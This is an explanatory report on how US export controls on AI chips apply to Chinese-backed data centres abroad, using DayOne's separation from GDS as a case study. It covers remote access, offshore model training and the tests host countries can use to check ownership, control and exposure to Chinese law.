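# Chinese-backed data centres abroad: which rules apply to them and how host countries check for diverted technology

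## How a data centre abroad can pass on controlled technology

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. In recent years Chinese companies have built or financed large data centres outside China, many of them in South-East Asia, and some of the businesses that run these sites have since separated from their Chinese parent companies. Governments care who owns or backs such a site because it may hold AI chips, a term used here for processors powerful enough at AI work to fall under US export controls, and for the servers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls within the US Commerce Department, requires a licence before anyone supplies AI chips to a Chinese company. A Chinese company can still get the technology from a data centre abroad. Someone can move the chips to the company,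 or the company can use them over a network, which is known as remote access. Until November 2026 US law treated these two cases very differently.

### Who owns what

The operator runs the building and supplies space, power and cooling, but often owns none of the servers inside. The tenant rents space from the operator and installs servers in it. A compute provider owns or leases servers and sells the use of them to others. Press reports often call such a company a "neocloud". The end user is the company whose work runs on the servers. One company can fill several of these roles, as two Indonesian sites show.

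| Role | What the company holds | Batam (plan of July 2025) | Jakarta (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Building, power, cooling | DayOne | Indosat |
| Tenant | A lease on the space, usually the servers too | Oracle | None: Indosat uses its own site |
| Compute provider | Servers, owned or leased | Oracle | Indosat |
| End user | A right to use the servers; its own data and models | Oracle's cloud customers | INF Tech |

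Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that the US company Oracle was to be the only tenant on plots on the Indonesian island of Batam belonging to DayOne, a Singapore operator that began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS. DayOne's largest customer overall was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The same operator can therefore have an American tenant at one site and a Chinese tenant at another, so assessing the operator is not enough to establish who is using the chips at a given site.

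The Jakarta case involved more companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the chips from Nvidia, the American designer of most of the chips in question, to Aivres, a US company that builds servers. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks from Aivres with 72 chips in each, 2,304 in all, for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Lawyers called the arrangement legal. Suspicion has since fallen more on Aivres than on INF Tech. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), a short machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes Aivres as the renamed US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server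 maker that the US blacklisted in 2023, and mentions federal investigations.

Investors may also back the compute provider. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes a fund that buys AI servers to lease them out. Its manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and put them in a Malaysian data centre. The operator of such a data centre may know its tenant well but not know who the end users are.

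### How US controls follow a chip abroad

US export controls continue to apply to a controlled item after it leaves the United States, wherever it is. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, distinguish three events. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and a transfer changes who uses it, or for what, within one foreign country. For example, if the owner of a server in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, ships it to Shenzhen, that is a reexport. If the owner sells it to the company in the next hall, that is a transfer, even if the server is not moved.

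Many AI chips never enter the United States. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Taiwanese trade figures that Huang and Lin cite. BIS applies US export controls to such goods through its foreign direct product rules, which cover items made abroad with US technology. There are more than a dozen of these rules, some tied to particular countries and others to particular companies or products, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Customs officers in a host country therefore cannot assume that a chip is outside US law because a shipping document shows it coming from Taiwan.

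Whether a given movement needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient, the location of the recipient's headquarters or of its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), and the purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies to which no one may supply controlled US items without a licence. The location of the headquarters or ultimate parent matters most for Chinese-backed data centres abroad. If either company is based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, the supplier of an AI chip needs a licence even for a delivery to Malaysia. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The usual concerns about purpose are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

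Under some of these tests, a company breaks the law even if it didn't know anything was wrong, for example by supplying a company on the Entity List without a licence. Controls on what the technology is used for mostly depend on "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly to include awareness of a high probability. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million in a settlement based on "reason to know", which Morgan Lewis call the first of its kind.

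General Prohibition 10 also applies to operators and lenders. Among other things, it forbids anyone to store, use, finance or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. An operator that never bought a chip can therefore breach it by knowingly keeping smuggled servers powered and cooled, as can a bank that knowingly finances them.

### Moving the chips

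The simplest route is to send the hardware on. Shipping AI chips to China has required a US licence since the advanced computing controls began, on 21 October 2022 according to Digitimes. Since 17 November 2023, the headquarters test has also covered Chinese companies' own sites in other countries. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, called such data centres the most worrying channel and considered that channel closed.

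The host country's own law may not control the same goods. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, though it offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade. Singapore's authorities also said they had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls. They could still prosecute false statements, and early in 2025 they charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misstating where Nvidia servers would end up. The servers had travelled from the United States to Singapore and on to Malaysia, and Singapore's government did not know their final destination. Paperwork on this route typically covers only the first legs of the journey.

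### Using the chips from a distance

Remote access was lawful for years because of an advisory opinion in which BIS (2009) told a company that selling computing over the internet did not count as an export. The seller ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service falls outside the regulations, and the seller does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that a customer uses on a server without downloading it.

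The 2009 opinion had limits. If the seller also sent the customer controlled software, or non-public manuals and technical help, that part was an export. A US person could not knowingly supply computing for missile work in certain countries, or for chemical or biological weapons anywhere. If a chip had reached the data centre under a licence that restricted who could use it, that restriction still applied unless no one could tell the cloud's machines apart.

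Under the 2009 opinion and the 2023 headquarters test, a Chinese company needed a licence to own AI chips in Malaysia but could rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner without one. Press reports in 2025 show companies organising themselves around this difference.

Huang and Lin give the most detailed account, of an AI developer they do not name. In early March 2025 four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once they had left.

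The developer had used the same data centre since July 2024, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer in late 2024 to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A host government would naturally rely on the data centre for information about the user, but in this case the data centre itself had requested the local front.

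In November, the Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, named Alibaba and ByteDance among the groups training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Its two sources said this offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The groups usually leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, instead trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans.

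Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Reuters said in *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) that it could not immediately verify its report. The Wall Street Journal's account, however, cites a corporate registry document as well as people involved in the trips. Together, the reports strongly suggest that the practice existed, but they give little indication of how common it was.

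Both newspapers wrote about a period when remote access was generally lawful, though it carried more legal risk than the operators who spoke to reporters suggested. In May 2025 BIS had warned that training AI models for companies from D:5 countries could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and that anyone who knew of such a use needed a licence. The general permission ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require a licence for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent. BIS (2026) presented this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The law firm Wiley reads the change as narrowing the 2009 position rather than completely reversing it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

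According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies. An operator that rented to such companies in 2025 has a good argument that it broke no rule, but BIS may disagree.

### Taking the results home

The engineers in the suitcase story flew back with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. This was at most about one per cent of the data they had brought. A company can instead send a file of that size over an ordinary internet connection if it can wait a little, and customs checks on hardware will not find it.

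US law has barely addressed this route. In its 2009 opinion, BIS reasoned that when a customer sends its results abroad, the company that supplied the computing is not the exporter, because the benefit goes to the customer. BIS has written only one control aimed at the parameters themselves, a classification for AI model weights (another name for parameters) in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It never enforced that control and removed it in November 2026. In practice, a Chinese company has needed no US licence to take home a model that it trained abroad. The controls apply to the chips and, since November 2026, to the computing. An inspector can still count the servers after training has finished, but the valuable product, the trained model, has gone.

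Non-public manuals or technical advice can fall under US controls even where the computing does not, so a provider whose engineers help a customer set up a training run has more to check than one that only rents out machines. Industry insiders in the Financial Times report say Chinese law bars companies from moving private data out of the country, so adapting a model to a Chinese client's own records has to be done in China.

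### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, BIS restricted China's ability to buy and make high-end chips (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The restrictions covered exports, reexports and transfers to or within China, and included new foreign direct product rules.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test and extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to more countries. It did not regulate cloud computing. BIS only asked for comments on whether to do so, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023).

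In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that capped how much computing power most countries could buy. Thea Kendler, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, told Huang and Lin that buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which could have included a bar on Chinese users. Press reports often go further and state that the rule would have ended offshore training by Chinese companies.

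In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. On the same day, BIS published guidance listing warning signs for suppliers, such as a cloud company that could not confirm that its users were not headquartered in China. The rule stayed in the regulations, and in February 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis was still advising clients that a later decision could revive it.

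On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. (The text uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the term.) The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing had by then come to apply worldwide, and BIS kept that scope. BIS also introduced a control on remote access. In addition, it introduced a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies that have a US headquarters or ultimate parent.

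## Judging whether an operator has separated from its Chinese parent

Several of these controls depend on where a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent, so an operator that began inside a Chinese group has good commercial reasons to show that it has left. Separating the operator's ownership, management and business from the parent can take years, and some parts usually lag behind others. A parent may give up most of its shares in the operator while its founder still chairs the operator, or while it still guarantees the operator's bank loans. Such an operator might pass the US tests of headquarters and ultimate parent and still rely heavily on its former parent.

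The table lists eight tests and the documents to ask for. A lender or licensing authority can demand most of these documents as a condition of a loan or permit, but a supplier usually has to rely on the public ones.

| Test | What to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and votes | Who can pass or block a decision | Shareholder register, articles of association, shareholders' agreement |
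| Board and chair | Who appoints the directors, and which other boards they sit on | Articles of association, director lists of both companies |
| Founder | Shares, votes and posts in both companies | Share-ownership tables in annual reports and prospectuses |
| Staff and systems | Who employs the staff, and who can log in | Payroll, software licences, lists of administrator accounts |
| Agreements with the former parent | Which services, commissions and guarantees remain, and until when | Related-party notes in both companies' accounts, termination agreements |
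| Finance | Who lends, who guarantees, who takes over after a default | Loan and security agreements, letters releasing guarantees |
| Customers | Each large customer's share of revenue and booked capacity | Audited accounts, prospectus, customer contracts |
| Chinese law | Which people, assets and records China can reach | Tax residence, staff list, asset register, location of records |

DayOne, formerly GDS International, is a good company to try the tests on. GDS publishes detailed accounts because its shares are listed in New York and Hong Kong, and DayOne filed a prospectus in October 2026 for a US listing that it has since shelved.

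### Shares and votes

William Huang founded GDS in 2006. GDS secured land in Johor and on Batam in 2021, and in May 2022 it set up a Cayman Islands company, headquartered in Singapore, to hold its business outside mainland China. *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, recounts this history alongside figures from the prospectus. The new company raised money from outside investors in three rounds, and GDS's stake shrank each time.

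| Date | GDS's stake | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, after the first round | 52.7% | Investors put in $672 million |
| 31 December 2024 | 35.6% | Investors put in a further $1.2 billion |
| Early 2026 | About 24% | Third round under way; DayOne bought back $385 million of shares from GDS |
| Late April 2026 | About 19.9% | More money in the third round |
| October 2026 (prospectus) | About 19.4% | Third round closed at $4.5 billion in total |

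The most important date in law and accounting is 31 December 2024. GDS's stake in DayOne fell below half that day, and GDS stopped counting it as a subsidiary, according to *Form 20-F*, GDS Holdings' 2024 annual report to the US securities regulator. The former subsidiary took the name DayOne the next day. Its removal from the parent's accounts is useful evidence of separation, since auditors have to accept it, but the accounting rules cover who controls the company, not whether the two companies' engineers still share a computer system.

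GDS's stake fell mostly because DayOne issued new shares to other investors, which left GDS with a smaller share of a bigger company. GDS has sold comparatively little. When DayOne bought back the $385 million of shares, GDS kept a holding worth more than $2.2 billion at the same price, according to GDS Holdings' *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), so it sold about 15 per cent of what it held. The property news site Mingtiandi reports that this sale alone recovered 95 per cent of GDS's original outlay. GDS therefore has little of its own money left at risk in DayOne but would still gain a great deal if DayOne succeeds.

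By the time of the prospectus, GDS was no longer the largest shareholder. Coatue, a US investment firm, and Hillhouse, an investment firm founded in Beijing, each held about 19.5 per cent, a tenth of a percentage point more than GDS, so DayOne has three main shareholders of almost equal size. Hillhouse affiliates bought GDS shares in a private placement in 2020. If Hillhouse and GDS voted together, they would have about 39 per cent. Nothing published suggests that they do, but an assessor should ask each of them for a written statement that no voting agreement exists, and ask who controls the fund through which Hillhouse invests.

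DayOne (2026) announced in June that the Indonesia Investment Authority, a state fund, had joined the third funding round. Although the fund is one of the smaller shareholders, its stake raises a different problem, because the Indonesian officials who supervise the Batam site now oversee a company in which their own government has invested.

Investors in private companies often hold special rights, such as vetoes over budgets, borrowing or a sale of the business, and a former parent can keep a veto after its stake has become small. Ownership percentages do not show these rights, which are set out in the articles of association and the shareholders' agreement. Share options also need checking. DayOne set up two option plans in 2024 that together cover up to 15 per cent of its share capital. If people who still work for GDS hold some of those options, they have a personal interest in both companies.

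### The board and the founder

Under the 2024 rounds, GDS and certain other investors may appoint directors in proportion to their stakes. On a board of ten, a 19.4 per cent stake would bring two seats. Rights like this often end when a company lists its shares. GDS's early investors, for example, had an agreement about board seats that lapsed when GDS went public in 2016. DayOne has not listed, so it is safest to assume that GDS can still appoint directors until somebody produces an amended agreement.

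DayOne (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was autonomous in governance, operations, finance and technology, and that over half its board consisted of "independent investor directors". This probably means directors chosen by investors other than GDS, whereas stock exchanges use "independent" more strictly, for directors with no significant ties to the company or its main shareholders. The announcement also introduced Lim Ah Doo as co-chairman alongside Huang, the chairman. Lim was also a director of GDS in March 2025, and remained one in March 2026. Comparing the two companies' lists of directors therefore shows that DayOne's chairman and co-chairman both sat on its former parent's board in early 2025.

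DayOne has since brought in outsiders. In May 2026 it appointed Nicolas Aguzin, who ran the Hong Kong stock exchange from 2021 to 2024 after more than 30 years at the bank J.P. Morgan. New directors help only if they can outvote the old ones on questions about GDS, so the assessor needs to know the voting rules as well as who the directors are.

Huang's position is the weakest point in DayOne's case that it has separated from GDS. He is chairman and chief executive of GDS. He stayed on as chairman of DayOne after both funding rounds in 2024, and still chaired both companies when Mingtiandi reported on DayOne's fundraising in 2026.

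Huang's post matters more because of his votes in GDS. GDS has two classes of share, and Huang holds all of the class that carries 20 votes a share on certain questions. In March 2025 this gave him 37.6 per cent of the votes on electing or removing six directors, who make up a simple majority of the board, but only 3.5 per cent on ordinary business. Huang therefore has a large say in who runs GDS, and GDS can appoint directors at DayOne. A company seeking a US listing must also disclose its directors' own shareholdings in its prospectus, so a DayOne prospectus would show any personal stake Huang holds in the company.

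GDS counts as a Chinese parent because its headquarters and main business are in China, although its largest shareholder, with 31.4 per cent of the votes on ordinary business in March 2025, is a company owned by Temasek, the Singapore state investor. An assessor who looked only at the largest shareholder's nationality would conclude that GDS was Singaporean.

When the two companies share a chairman, an assessor can test their separation by examining deals between them. DayOne paid GDS $385 million to buy back its own shares while Huang chaired both companies. New investors were paying the same price per share in the third round, which is good evidence that DayOne did not overpay. The assessor should also read the minutes to see who negotiated, whether Huang voted, and whether the other directors had their own advisers. If DayOne cannot produce such minutes for a deal of this size, it is unlikely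 to have them for smaller ones.

### Staff, systems and old agreements

DayOne's claim to run its own operations and technology is harder to check from outside. In the same annual report, GDS lists what it and DayOne provided to each other before the split, including sales commission, purchasing, a licence, guarantees and management support. Each arrangement should have an end date or a replacement, and the assessor can ask for the contract that ended it.

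The licence deserves particular attention because GDS has developed a software platform that shows in real time how its data centres are performing. If DayOne still uses that platform, or a copy that GDS maintains, people in Shanghai may be able to watch the power and cooling of each hall, and a sudden change in power use can reveal when a tenant installs servers or begins a large job. The platform would not give access to tenants' data, because tenants run their own servers. But a person with an administrator's account might be able to open doors or switch off cooling, depending on which systems are connected. The host country can check for such access by asking for the software licence, a current list of administrator accounts and a record of remote logins. An engineer on site can compare the list with the accounts shown in the system.

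Staff move more gradually than shares do. In March 2025, one of the five people through whom GDS held some of its main Chinese companies was its former senior vice-president for South-East Asia. If that manager had gone on to work for DayOne, they would have had a formal role in both groups at once. There may be a harmless explanation, such as outdated paperwork, but an assessor should still follow up this kind of link by asking for each senior manager's employment contract and a declaration of posts held elsewhere.

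GDS also helped deal with DayOne's customers. At the end of 2024 it owed DayOne money, mainly data-centre fees it had collected from a customer on DayOne's behalf. DayOne has since ended a "customer support arrangement" with GDS, and told investors that the cost of settling it, along with share-based pay for staff, contributed to its larger losses. The settlement payment suggests that the arrangement was still running when DayOne announced its autonomy in January 2025.

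Ending the agreement was a real and costly step towards separation. The wording of the termination agreement now matters because it determines whether GDS still earns commission on existing customers, whether it has promised not to compete for them abroad, and whether its sales staff in China still handle the relationship. The last point matters in practice because DayOne first gained its most important customer through GDS.

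### Guarantees, loans and the shelved listing

GDS had promised to pay many of DayOne's debts if DayOne could not, and these promises outlasted the split. At the end of 2024 they included the following:

- guarantees for bank loans, under which DayOne owed $863 million, with the loans falling due between May 2025 and August 2028;
- guarantees for a further $240 million that banks had themselves guaranteed on DayOne's behalf;
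- unconditional guarantees to landlords, on leases of up to 30 years;
- guarantees to customers that DayOne would perform its contracts, for terms of up to 25 years.

GDS judged it very unlikely that it would have to pay under its guarantees for DayOne. Even so, a guarantor has a strong interest in how the borrower behaves, and it becomes the borrower's creditor if it pays. The bank guarantees will end as DayOne repays or refinances the loans, but the guarantees to landlords and customers could last into the 2050s unless their holders agree to release GDS. A lender assessing DayOne should ask for the signed release for each guarantee and treat any guarantee without one as still in force.

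DayOne no longer needs GDS for new money. It has raised about $6.4 billion in equity since 2022, and it arranged 15 billion ringgit of debt in Malaysia in June 2025 and again in October 2026. But it still depends on outside funding. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.11 billion on land, construction and equipment, about six times its revenue, while its operations brought in only $14 million in cash. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, takes these figures from the prospectus. DayOne owed $4.43 billion in loans at the end of June. The loan documents show which banks would decide what happens to the company if it missed a payment, and whether any of them are Chinese state banks with a claim on its shares or buildings.

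The listing was supposed to supply part of that money. DayOne (2026) announced on 5 October that it had filed its registration statement, and according to press reports it could raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. By 21 October DayOne was considering a smaller sale or a delay. It has now put the listing on hold because investors had begun to doubt the high valuations of AI infrastructure, according to 信報's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report that draws on Bloomberg. DayOne may try again in 2027.

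The delay affects the tests of separation in two ways. A listed company must publish its audited accounts and dealings with related parties every year, but DayOne does not yet have to. Its October prospectus will therefore go out of date, and a host government or lender that wants newer figures will have to secure them by contract. The delay could also affect who owns the company. If DayOne has not listed by the end of 2030, a specified majority of its preferred shareholders can make it begin a formal exit process, which could include a sale, possibly to a Chinese buyer. A host's approval based on today's shareholders should therefore lapse, or at least be reviewed, when control changes.

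### One customer with two-thirds of the revenue

DayOne's largest customer accounted for 69.4 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and 69.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. The prospectus does not name the customer but describes it as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The news site The Information identified it as ByteDance, according to both 郑 and 智东西. Bloomberg has also reported that ByteDance is the largest customer, so the identification is about as certain as it can be without access to the contract.

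ByteDance accounted for roughly $354 million of DayOne's $512 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Oracle came second with about 15 per cent. Without ByteDance, DayOne's revenue would have been about $158 million, against loans of more than $4 billion.

GDS won ByteDance as a customer in 2020, before DayOne existed, and expanded into South-East Asia the following year, as TikTok was growing there. By September 2026 ByteDance had committed to rent 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, about 36 per cent of the 2.3 gigawatts that customers have booked. DayOne should become less dependent on ByteDance as it finishes the buildings that others have reserved, provided those customers take up their space on time. According to The Information's report, ByteDance's share of contracted commitments for 2027 is already below half.

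These figures don't show how many AI chips ByteDance uses at DayOne's sites. Revenue shows only how much DayOne depends on ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly rents the capacity to deliver video and process online purchases, and much of that work can run on ordinary servers. The Financial Times report on offshore training did not link ByteDance's work to DayOne.

### Keeping the foreign business: Bridge Data Centres

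Bridge Data Centres took the opposite route, separating from its Chinese sister company when Bain Capital, a US private-equity firm, sold the Chinese business and kept Bridge. Bain had earlier combined Bridge, which operated outside China, with the Chinese operator ChinData. The combined group, Chindata, filed for a US listing in 2020, when ByteDance accounted for 81.6 per cent of its revenue, according to Data Center Dynamics.

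Bridge's separation is cleaner than DayOne's under the ownership tests. Bain, the owner of both Bridge and the Chinese business, was American, so no Chinese parent kept a minority stake in Bridge from earlier ownership. Instead of following a parent's shrinking stake through successive funding rounds, as with DayOne, the assessor relies almost entirely on the contract by which Bain sold the Chinese business. It should show how long the two companies will continue to share software and staff, who keeps the designs, and whether either company still sells on the other's behalf.

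DayOne and Bridge may get much the same result on the customer test. The 81.6 per cent figure covers the whole group in 2020, so it doesn't show how much of Bridge's revenue comes from ByteDance today. But it shows that an operator can have an American owner and rely on a Chinese customer more heavily than DayOne does. If a host country screens only for Chinese shareholders, it will examine DayOne closely but not Bridge, although both may be renting space to the same company.

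### What Chinese law can still require

Selling shares does not free a company from Chinese law if its people, property or records are still in China. Four groups of laws matter most to a data-centre operator.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and it allows the intelligence services to ask them for help. The law has no clear territorial limit, and lawyers have long argued, most visibly over the telecoms company Huawei, about whether it binds a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. DayOne has a stronger argument than a subsidiary would that the law does not bind it, because it is a Cayman Islands company with headquarters in Singapore and no majority Chinese parent. The law still covers GDS and any Chinese citizen on DayOne's staff. The realistic worry for an operator is a request to an individual,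 such as an engineer with access to the building's control systems.

China's data laws are more likely to obstruct a host country's investigation than to compel the operator to disclose information. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. If a Malaysian investigator wanted to know who approved a tenant in 2023, when DayOne was still GDS International, and the emails were on a server in Shanghai, GDS might be unable to hand them over lawfully. The host can address this by having the operator copy its old contracts, customer files and access records to the host country as part of the separation, while both companies still have reasons to cooperate. China's data and privacy laws can also apply to some activities abroad, for example when a foreign company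 handles the personal data of people in China to sell to them.

China also restricts exports of its own technology. Under the Export Control Law of 2020 and a separate list of restricted technologies, a company may need permission to send certain know-how out of the country, including by licensing it or contributing it to a joint venture. China added personalised recommendation technology to the list in 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. A parent that hands over software or designs during a separation can be making such an export. Much of what a data-centre operator uses, such as cooling systems and prefabricated modules, is probably too ordinary to need a licence, but the assessor should ask whether anyone checked. If DayOne relied on technology from GDS that needed approval, the Chinese government could block updates to it and so keep some influence.

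China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 creates the most direct conflict. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. An operator that cut off a Chinese tenant because of US export controls could face such a claim. The outcome would depend on whether the Chinese authorities regarded the US rule as discriminatory, and the effect of a judgment on the operator would depend largely on what it owned in China.

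These laws have most force where China can act on people or property within its borders, so the assessor should list which of the operator's people and property China can reach. A founder who lives in Shanghai and runs a Chinese company is far more exposed than a Singaporean manager who has never worked in China. A Chinese engineer in Johor may be exposed through family in China, but the engineer's nationality is no sign of disloyalty. Requiring at least two people to open a data hall, copy access records or change a control system is a better safeguard than a ban on hiring Chinese staff, which would be crude and, in many countries, illegal.

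DayOne has a site in Hong Kong, and in November 2026 it took out a bank loan of HK$1.86 billion to refinance and expand it. Most mainland laws do not apply in Hong Kong unless Beijing adds them to an annex of the Basic Law, the territory's constitution, but Hong Kong has its own national security laws. China could therefore put the site under pressure, though less easily than a building in Shanghai. It could also influence DayOne through GDS's remaining stake, because the Chinese government can tell GDS how to vote.

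Chinese tax law provides a useful test of where a company is run. A company registered abroad can owe 25 per cent Chinese tax on its worldwide income if the body that actually manages its business, staff, accounts and property is in China. GDS warned in its report for 2024 that the tax authorities might treat GDS itself or its overseas subsidiaries in this way, because most of its managers and the managers of some of those subsidiaries were in China. An assessor can likewise check where DayOne's business, staff, accounts and property are managed. If the managers who decide on budgets, appointments and large contracts work in Singapore, and Singapore's tax authority has certified the company as resident there, DayOne's claim to a Singapore headquarters is much stronger.

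### Which matters more, the stake or the customer?

Sceptics can argue that GDS's stake hardly matters any more, because DayOne would still get more than two-thirds of its revenue from ByteDance even if it bought back every share GDS owns. On this view, the separation was mainly a formality. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* calls the company a "Singapore flip", the usual name for moving a business's legal home to Singapore, and points out that the deal at the end of 2024 gave it the ownership structure for independence and brought in US investors. Any Chinese data-centre group with a foreign arm could take the same steps.

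Dependence on a customer can also affect how well an operator polices its site. An operator is supposed to notice and report undeclared servers that a tenant brings in, but it has a strong incentive to overlook them if it could not pay its debts without that tenant. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne told its lenders in late 2026 that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a tenant under suspicion. But Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts, and ByteDance, DayOne's main customer, has booked more than 46 times as much. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how DayOne would act in a dispute with ByteDance.

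One argument for taking the stake seriously is that a customer has influence over an operator but no authority. It can complain, bargain or take its next project elsewhere, but it cannot appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive or vote on a sale of the company. DayOne's contracts also protect it better than the revenue figure suggests. They run for 10 to 15 years and require customers to pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not, so ByteDance could not simply stop paying if an inspection angered it. Plenty of operators with no Chinese history also rent to Chinese companies, and a test based on revenue alone would classify a Malaysian or American operator as Chinese once it signed a large enough lease with one of them.

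Those contracts give less protection to a company growing as fast as DayOne. It needs new orders to justify its spending on construction, and ByteDance can withhold them without breaking any agreement. A long lease also ties the operator to the customer. If DayOne ended ByteDance's contracts for a breach it could not prove, it would lose the income and might have to pay damages.

The two measures are best assessed separately because they relate to different risks. The stake, the chairman and the old agreements affect who can give orders to the people who run the building. They matter most for the physical security of chips, access to control systems and the operator's legal status. ByteDance's share of revenue is a better guide to whether the operator will enforce rules against its largest tenant, and it is a reason to look closely at remote access. A host that cares mainly about who uses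 the computing power would gain little from forcing GDS to sell its last 19.4 per cent. It would gain more from a right to inspect ByteDance's halls without DayOne's consent, because DayOne may be unwilling to upset its largest customer.

Published evidence suggests that DayOne has largely separated from GDS in ownership and new funding, but not in leadership as long as Huang chairs both companies. The old guarantees need checking one at a time. A host or lender could reasonably make its approval conditional on a chairman with no post at GDS, signed releases for the guarantees, and an outside engineer's report confirming that GDS staff have no access to DayOne's systems. DayOne could meet these conditions without losing any customers. Reducing its dependence on ByteDance will take years, and until then the host has to rely on checks that don't depend on the operator.

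## Working out which US rules apply after a separation

Three US licence requirements for AI chips matter most to a data centre abroad, and each depends on a different fact.

| Requirement | When a supplier needs a licence | Where it applies | Minimum quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters requirement (November 2023) | The company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau | Worldwide | None |
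| Five-country requirement (November 2026) | The chips are going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Those five countries | None |
| Remote-access requirement, § 744.24 (November 2026) | The chips are for a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Worldwide | More than 12,000,000 TPP |

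A successful separation frees an operator from the headquarters requirement when it buys AI chips itself. The five-country and remote-access requirements still apply, because an operator that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore keeps its data centre in Malaysia and may still have Chinese tenants.

Anyone assessing a delivery of servers can ask five questions in order: which chip do the servers contain, which country are they going to, which company will receive them, where is that company's ultimate parent headquartered, and whose work will the chips run? One delivery can need a licence on several grounds, so it is worth answering all five.

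### Which chip, and which country

The seller should be able to give the item's export classification. BIS lists AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Some servers fall under another heading, for example because they use encryption, and have a number ending in ".z". According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access requirement covers all of these, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory.

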